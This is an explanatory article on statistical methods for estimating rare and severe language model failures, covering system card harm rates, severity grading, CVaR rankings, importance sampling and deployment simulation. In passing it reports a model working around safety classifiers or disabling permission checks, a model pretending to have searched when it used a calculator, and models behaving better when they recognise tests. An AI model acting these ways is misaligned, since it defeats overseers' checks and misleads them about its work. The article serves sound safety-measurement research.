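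However, the test changed between the two models. According to *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances, where Fable 5.1 later proved weak. Anthropic also warns that routine updates to its tests change the results for older models. Scores are comparable within a table but may not be across years.

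### What developers report

Developers publish a *system card* with each major model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It gives separate results for the model without added instructions, which software developers can access through the API, and for the chat site Claude.ai, where Anthropic adds safety instructions. Anthropic ran both sets of tests without the further safeguards it uses in production.

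| Test of Fable 5.1 | API | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| All areas, single requests | 94.67% ± 0.73% | 99.53% ± 0.08% |
| Child safety, single requests | 99.90% ± 0.15% | 99.98% ± 0.05% |
| Child safety, conversations | 84% ± 6% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, single requests | 99.30% ± 0.34% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, conversations | 60% ± 14% | 94% ± 7% |

On suicide and self-harm, the model responded safely to more than 99% of single requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of conversations. The conversation test is harder, because a simulated user can gradually steer the conversation towards harm and one bad reply fails it. But someone who read only the overall score for single requests would not know about this weakness.

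The error bars measure uncertainty about the rate, not how bad the failures are. They are also unreliable near 100%. The interval 99.90% ± 0.15% extends to 100.05%, which is impossible. Scores of exactly 100% have no error bars, even though a test without failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero.

Results by category are more informative than an overall average. If the 16 areas had equal numbers of prompts, a model that failed on every prompt in one area and none elsewhere would score 93.75%, less than a point below Fable 5.1. It would get the same score whether that area was biological weapons or something much less dangerous.

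Fable 5.1 scored 1.67 points below Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic reports that most of the difference came from illegal substances. If the areas are of equal size, its score for illegal substances must have been at least 13 points lower. In one case, the model refused to give an injection dose but described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic says its grading is deliberately conservative and that many of the flagged responses actively discouraged drug use. A harm rate can therefore exaggerate a problem as well as understate one.

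Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model improved in conversations about biological weapons but got worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Whether this makes it safer overall depends on how much weight each area deserves, but an average over conversations would weight each area by its number of conversations.

Some parts of the cards include severity. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic distinguishes failed responses from borderline ones for election integrity. In the Fable 5.1 card, it reports finding no jailbreak of critical severity. It also reports that the model worked around safety classifiers or started other agents with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Model B also has a failure rate of 0.01%, so this figure is reassuring only together with Anthropic's description of the incidents, in which the model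 was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a *safe completion rate*, the share of responses and actions that OpenAI's policies allow. The prompts are based on difficult cases from real use, including ones that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Testing on difficult cases is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but multiplying the resulting error rate by the number of users would not give a valid estimate of total harm.

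OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its tests with fixed jailbreak prompts. It also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. That comparison comes closer to distinguishing model A from model B, but it still combines all higher-severity flags into one count.

### Evaluations that grade severity

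Severity matters even more when a model can act. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that producing unsafe text is not the same as sending an unauthorised email. A model can also do damage without writing anything offensive, for example by silently changing a database query.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the most severe action in each episode on a scale that starts at L0, meaning no consequential action. Without any defence, three of the four models tested stayed at L0 in every episode. The fourth, GPT-4o mini, had an attack success rate of 48%, but 62% of its episodes reached L4 or L6. So at least 14% of its episodes included a severe action but did not count as successful attacks.

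A filter on the agent's tools reduced the attack success rate to zero, but one episode still reached L4 through a channel that the filter didn't block. So a score of zero can miss severe actions, though one episode, or 2% of the test, is too little evidence to estimate how often this happens. The test also used only one family of attacks.

*MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests models as mental health counsellors, grades each conversation from 1 to 5 for clinical severity. Its attack success rate counts every conversation graded 2 or higher as a failure, so a model whose failures are all grade 2 can get the same rate as one whose failures are all grade 5. Raising the cut-off to 4 would reduce the first model's rate to zero and leave the second's unchanged.

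### Ranking models by their worst responses

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) keeps the grades and ranks models by the CVaR of a combined harm score. It uses one response from each of 11 models to each of 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects, many involving stereotypes about demographic groups. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 judged the responses without being told which model had written them.

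The judges' answers produce a score between 0 and 1 for each of four kinds of harm: bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. Abhishek and colleagues combine the three judges' scores with a formula whose result lies between the average and the highest score. If two judges give 0 and the third gives 1, the result is 0.78, whereas the average is 0.33. A serious problem reported by only one judge therefore affects the combined score more than it would affect an average.

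If h₁ to h₄ are the four resulting scores, the *cumulative log-risk* of a response is

L = −Σ log(1 − hᵢ + 0.000001)

The small constant keeps the logarithm finite when a score is exactly 1. Each model's main result is its 95% CVaR, the average of L over the worst 5% of prompts, or about 45 prompts. The table gives six of the 11 models. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of a model's total log-risk that comes from those prompts.

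| Model | Mean log-risk | 95% CVaR | Share from the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 19% |

In this table, the lower a model's average, the more its harm is concentrated in a few prompts. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured harm came from 45 of the 901 prompts. This is a good reason to examine a model's worst responses even when its average is excellent.

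The case for ranking by CVaR is weaker. Abhishek and colleagues say that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail, but their summary of the 11 models contains no such pair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro have nearly the same average and differ by only 8% in CVaR. They are also the only two models that change places when ranked by CVaR instead of the average.

The choice of judges has a larger effect. Removing either the Claude or the Gemini judge reverses the order of three of the 55 pairs of models. Abhishek and colleagues therefore recommend sorting models into broad risk tiers rather than relying on exact ranks. They could distinguish 80% of pairs with 95% confidence.

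### Whether the scale can support an average

CVaR is an average, so it requires a scale on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in severity. The judges rate severity from 1 to 10, but the step from 9 to 10 may not be as large as the step from 1 to 2. The logarithm also stretches the top of the scale. A score of 0.9 for one kind of harm adds 2.3 to L, a score of 0.99 adds 4.6, and a score of 1 adds 13.8. That maximum depends only on the small constant, so changing the constant to 0.001 would halve it to 6.9 with no change in the responses.

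Abhishek and colleagues also calculate a combined score H on a scale from 0 to 1, with L ≈ −log(1 − H). Because L stretches differences between H scores near 1, averaging L instead of H can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose half of one model's worst responses have an H of 0.5 and the other half 0.99, while all of another model's worst responses have an H of 0.9. The second model is worse on average H (0.9 compared with 0.745), but the first is worse on average L (2.65 compared with 2.30).

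This also happens in the results, where Gemini 2.5 Pro has a slightly lower CVaR than Qwen3-235B on the L scale but a slightly higher one on the H scale. Ratios are even less reliable. DeepSeek-Chat's CVaR is 3.4 times Claude Sonnet 4.5's on the L scale but only 1.3 times on the H scale.

Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are only "ordinally meaningful", so a higher score is worse but the size of the difference has no fixed meaning. They nevertheless describe a "threefold increase" in worst-case harm, although an ordinal scale can't establish that one model's worst responses are three times as harmful as another's. It also can't represent a failure that is 1,000 times worse than a minor one. The scores are still useful for finding responses that deserve attention, and large gaps between models probably reflect real differences.

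Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested. Refusing to answer can also lower the measured harm, so a model with a low harm score isn't necessarily useful.

### The defence of averages

An average over many prompts is stable. If a model fails on 5% of 10,000 independent prompts, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, so a developer who runs the same test on two versions can detect a fairly small increase in the failure rate. The highest severity in the same test may depend on a single response, which the model might not repeat.

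A single example also has little influence on an average. A developer who trained a model to refuse the one prompt behind its worst known failure could greatly improve its worst-case score, even if similar prompts still produced harmful responses. In a test with 10,000 prompts, the same fix would lower the harm rate by only 0.01 percentage points. A critic also can't ruin a model's average by finding one shocking response.

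SHARP partly supports using averages, because ranking models by the mean gives almost the same order as ranking them by the tail. For biased or unreliable answers to social questions, mild and severe failures seem to occur in the same models. A model that almost never says anything offensive might still, very rarely, help with something like a biological weapon, so there is less reason to expect the same pattern there.

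Worst-case scores also depend on how hard the testers searched. The company 10a Labs tested Fable 5.1 with more than 6,700 prompts and got no output that an attacker could use as a cyberweapon. Other testers obtained components of working attacks, but only after a lot of manual work and with a second AI model supplying the critical steps. If developers had to publish the worst response they had found, those that tested most carefully would tend to have the worst scores.

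Fixing the number of attempts an attacker gets reduces this problem. In one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI gives an attacker a set number of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it resists all of them. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of working, the model would resist a single attempt 99% of the time, but all of 100 attempts only 37% of the time. Results are comparable when the attackers and number of attempts are the same, though a more skilled attacker could still do better.

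Choosing severity weights takes judgement, and so does using a simple harm rate, which gives every failure the same weight. A developer can avoid choosing weights by publishing the number of failures at each level of severity, along with the number of prompts and responses. Readers can then apply their own weights. After 10,000 responses, a typical report would list ten minor failures for model A and one extreme failure for model B, but there is a 37% chance that it would list no failures for model B.

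## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

If model B never fails in a test, this puts an upper bound on its plausible failure rate but does not show that it is safe. The bound is usually far too loose for a service that answers a billion queries a day, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate how often rare failures happen without waiting for them to turn up by chance.

### The rule of three

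Suppose a model fails with probability p on each of n independent tests. It passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the *rule of three*, if model B produces 10,000 responses without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.03%, three times the true rate. After a million clean responses, the bound is three in a million, which still allows 3,000 failures a day at a billion queries a day. Lowering that to one failure a day would take three billion clean responses.

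The rule assumes that the test prompts resemble real use, that the judge detects every failure, and that the tests are independent. A million responses to the same 1,000 prompts provide a lot of information about those prompts, but for predicting behavior on other prompts they are closer to 1,000 tests than to a million.

Estimating a failure rate takes even more tests than bounding it. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating a rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error a tenth of that size, takes about ten million tests.

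### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A model that refuses a request once may not refuse it every time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, none worded as a jailbreak. For each request, they generated one response by always choosing the most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 more at random. A judge model scored all the responses.

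| Model | Prompts with a harmful single response | Prompts with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of prompts with a harmful response rose from about 5 to about 232. A prompt counts if even one response in 10,000 is harmful, so the increase doesn't mean that most of the model's responses were harmful.

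Some of these may be false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would flag a completely harmless prompt 63% of the time over 10,000 samples. The judge flagged only 17.9% of the prompts for Olmo-3-7B, so if its errors were spread evenly over the prompts, it wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of that model's responses. Its error rate may have been higher on the other models' responses, so the 74.0% is best read as an upper estimate.

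### Sampling from an unsafe model and reweighting

Generating 10,000 responses to every prompt is expensive. *Importance sampling* reduces the number by sampling from a different model, one that produces harmful responses much more often, and then correcting for the difference. For k sampled responses x₁ to x_k, the estimate is

estimated probability = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge labels the response harmful and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the tested model's probability of writing exactly that response, and q(xᵢ) is the unsafe model's. Anyone with access to the models' weights can easily compute p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ), because both models assign a probability to every token.

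Suppose the tested model has a 0.01% chance of responding harmfully to a prompt, and the unsafe model is 1,000 times as likely to write each harmful response. Each harmful sample then has a weight of 0.001. About 50 of 500 samples from the unsafe model are harmful, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.01%. If the 500 samples came from the tested model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

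Angell and colleagues used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to get matching estimates. In their experiments, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

The formula gives the right answer on average, but that average can depend on a rare event. Suppose the tested model has a second kind of harmful response, also with a probability of 0.01%, which the unsafe model writes only once in a million samples. The true total is then 0.02%. In 99.95% of batches of 500, the second kind doesn't appear and the estimate is about 0.01%. In nearly all the others, it appears once, with a weight of 100, and raises the estimate to about 20%. A developer who runs the method once will almost certainly get about half the true value.

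Comparison with ordinary sampling can't rule this out for very rare responses. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 are consistent with a true probability anywhere between about 0.05% and 0.18%, and when the true probability is below one in 10,000, a sample of that size usually contains no harmful responses. Some of the reported estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which is too low to check with any practical number of ordinary samples.

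Angell and colleagues also found that a prompt's risk depends heavily on its wording. They had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and adding no tricks. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of responding harmfully to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in eight million, but it rose to 28% for the worst of the 25 rewrites. Even a precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to what happens when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

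Risk estimates for many prompts are more useful than an estimate for one, because they can help predict the highest risk among new prompts. If a share s of prompts have a risk above some level, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their 7,725 rewrites to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the rewrites at random, so most requests in the second group also appeared in the first in different words, which made prediction easier than it would be for unfamiliar requests.

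### Concentrating tests where failures cluster

Importance sampling also works on prompts. Kim and colleagues wrote nine templates for school maths problems and produced about 100,000 versions of each by changing names and numbers. They tested three models and counted a failure only when a majority vote over several answers was wrong or tied, which filters out most random errors.

The remaining failures clustered around particular values. In three cases, a single value in the problem accounted for 81% to 86% of all failures. For example, gpt-oss-20b often failed when a problem involved the fraction 2/7, and once calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

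Their algorithm, the *cross-entropy method*, uses this pattern:

1. Draw problems with every value equally likely, and record the failures.
2. Make the values that occur in failures more likely, and draw again.
3. After ten rounds, estimate the failure rate by reweighting, as in the formula above.

Suppose a model fails on one problem in 1,000, and every failure involves the same one of 20 possible fractions. If the algorithm learns to choose that fraction half the time instead of 5% of the time, the failure rate among the sampled problems rises to 1%. Each failure has a weight of 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, so the estimate is still 0.1%, but it is based on ten times as many failures.

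The largest saving was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template with a vote over 16 answers, where the algorithm needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for equally precise results. With a vote over four answers on the same template, it saved almost nothing. Many other savings were only a few-fold, and the algorithm saved nothing where failures were spread widely.

"Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000, but the paper's precise estimates are for failure rates of roughly one in 10,000 and above. The algorithm needs some failures to learn from, so Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template that produced too few. Where a million runs produced no failures, they report an upper bound of 5.3 in a million on the failure rate. They calculate this bound as in the rule of three, but with 0.5% in place of 5%.

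Maths templates also differ from harmful requests because each problem has a known correct answer, and a short list of values with known probabilities describes every possible prompt. To use this method for harmful requests, a developer would have to build a similar way to judge responses and a similar description of the possible requests and their probabilities. The estimate would apply only to the requests that the description covers.

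### Breaking a rare event into common ones

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, present RARETRAP, which needs only a model's responses and not its weights. It works through a series of nested events, each a little rarer than the last:

P(rare event) = P(first event) × P(second | first) × P(third | second) × …

They applied it to responses that run on far too long. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the aim was to estimate the probability of a response of at least 6,000 tokens:

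1. They sent 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the responses had at least 492 tokens.
2. Starting from the prompts behind those responses, they made random changes and kept a change only if the new response still had at least 492 tokens. In the resulting set of 1,000, the longest tenth had at least 1,022 tokens.
3. They repeated this from 1,022 tokens, and the longest tenth now had at least 2,243.
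4. They repeated it from 2,243 tokens, and about 23% of the final set reached 6,000.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 0.023%. It took 3,700 evaluations. The same number of random prompts would have produced fewer than one such response on average.

These probabilities refer to artificial prompts, each a string of 40 tokens that a random procedure picks from a small language model's vocabulary. When the researchers sent these prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them. The choice of small model also greatly affects the estimates. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated probability of extremely repetitive output was 5.0% with one small model and 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues say that the numbers are for comparing models under the same prompt distribution and don't estimate how often users will run into the problem.

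Nested events also require a score that rises gradually towards the failure. Length works well because a response of 6,000 tokens must first pass 2,243 tokens. If a model either refuses or gives complete instructions for a weapon, there are no intermediate events to use. The researchers checked RARETRAP against ordinary sampling in four cases and found good agreement, but they don't claim the same accuracy for much rarer events.

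### Extrapolating from the highest scores

The methods described so far search for failures and then adjust their estimates to account for the search. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from prompts that came close to failing. A prompt that produces a harmful response once in 1,000 attempts is much closer to failure than one that does so once in a billion, even if neither fails in an ordinary test.

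If p is the probability that a prompt produces the harmful behaviour, the prompt's score is

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line among the highest scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. The highest score among n prompts should be near the level that one prompt in n exceeds, so setting S(ψ) = 1/n gives the forecast:

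ψ = −(log n + b) / a

(Jones and colleagues print b with the opposite sign in this last formula.)

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts and the fitted line runs from a score of −2.0 for the top 1 in 100 to −1.5 for the top 1 in 1,000. The slope a is then about −4.6 and b is about −13.8. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds 0.5 to the highest score:

| Share of prompts above this score | Score | Probability of harmful behaviour |
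|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 (forecast) | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 (forecast) | 19% |

None of the tested prompts is likely to produce a harmful response in a single attempt. But among 100,000 prompts, the developer should expect one that produces a harmful response in about one of every five attempts.

When the method used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, its forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the tests on dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

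Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because it can be computed exactly from a model's weights. Other sentences could convey the same information, so this probability understates the true risk. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts remained fairly accurate.

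Jones and colleagues always drew the evaluation prompts and the simulated deployment prompts from the same source. They did not test what happens when the sources differ, and they point out that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

### Why the forecast can be far too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. Forecasts from 44 evaluation prompts were too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the true probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were no more predictable than smaller ones.

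Part of the error is chance. Random variation among the ten highest scores tends to push the forecast up, so it can't explain forecasts that are consistently too low. Those may occur because the scores of very rare prompts rise faster than the straight line, or because the evaluation lacks a whole kind of prompt. If one prompt in 500 uses an effective attack, a sample of 44 has a 92% chance of including none, while a deployment with 5,000 prompts includes about ten. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and drawing it differently can't account for the missing ones.

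A larger evaluation can help. In a separate analysis of a similar score for one of the smaller models, the forecast was still too low on average with 1,000 prompts but slightly too high with 5,000.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment, use the evaluation set to forecast the deployment result, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error. However, a model could become more predictable by failing more often. When they trained on one fixed split without a safeguard against this, the forecast improved but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore lets a prompt's score influence training only in the direction that lowers its risk.

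They tested this in two settings where rare inputs cause most of the danger:

- In a language task, a small model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that the researchers had optimised against the model. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that simply lowered the risk. Both kinds of training made leaks much less likely.
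- In a gridworld, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding traps, and about 0.15% of the maps contained many of them. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as with ordinary reward training. When the researchers also applied a correction to the forecasts, the factors were 52 and 26.

Training was harder on real prompts. In the first runs on the toxic WildChat prompts, the models' replies collapsed, mostly into strings of asterisks, which made the improved forecasts meaningless. A gentler version of the training kept the replies normal, reduced the forecasts' squared error by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts.

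In the password task, the score covered only the first word of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked more than 8,000 longer replies from a larger model. The model leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards.

### Replaying past conversations

All of these estimates depend on having the right prompts, and a company with millions of users already has a large supply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses them. The method, which OpenAI published in June 2026, has four steps:

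1. Take a random sample of past conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use another model to label the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or lying about the use of tools, and treat the resulting rates as forecasts.
4. After release, measure the same rates in real conversations and compare.

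Unlike most safety testing, this work includes a step, the fourth, that shows how wrong the forecasts were. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real rates. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

The average error across models and categories was a factor of 1.75, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies would typically mean a real rate of about 6 or 18. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the live system, such as the way tools responded, rather than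 from changes in what users asked. Without the simulation differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they were closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, but it rarely recognises replayed conversations as tests. When the researchers asked a model whether conversations were tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the examples in each group of traditional tests.

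The method can't measure very rare failures. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers checked about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They calculated that this check could reliably detect only misbehaviour that occurs in at least 0.00286% of conversations, or about one in 35,000. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 cases on average and almost certainly at least ten, which they assumed was enough to detect a new pattern. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's post about the same work, puts the lowest rate the forecasts can measure at one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure just below that rate would occur nearly 5,000 times a day.

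Sampling more conversations would lower the floor. Williams and colleagues also suggest using importance sampling again, by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. Neither helps with failures that no past conversation could trigger, such as misuse of a tool that earlier models didn't have. The sample also left out business accounts and software that uses the models through the API, where the risks may differ.

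### Frequency without severity

These methods estimate how often a model fails, but a cost limit also requires knowing how much harm each failure does. If a model fails at most three times in a million responses, its expected harm per response is at most three millionths of the worst possible harm. That bound is of little use to a developer who doesn't know how bad the worst case is, and when harm is heavy-tailed, the expected harm depends almost entirely on the worst case.

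Most of the measurements ignore severity. Angell and colleagues' judge grades responses on a five-point scale, but they count everything in the top two grades as equally harmful. The scale also measures how much a response would help a malicious user, not how much damage would follow. OpenAI's simulation counts the cases in each category without grading their severity. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability of a failure, whatever its severity.

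In principle, a developer could estimate expected harm directly by replacing h in the reweighting formula with a severity score. The unsafe model would then have to produce the most severe responses often enough, and the scores would need a scale that supports averaging.

RARETRAP comes closest to measuring a whole tail, but it measures response length, not harm. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 10% of responses had at least 492 tokens, 1% had at least 1,022, 0.1% had at least 2,243 and 0.023% had at least 6,000. The first three points fit a Pareto law with α close to 3, but that law predicts a share of about 0.005% at 6,000 tokens, which is too low by more than a factor of four. A similar curve for harm would let a developer calculate the expected cost, the CVaR or the chance of exceeding any threshold, but none of these studies measures one for real use.
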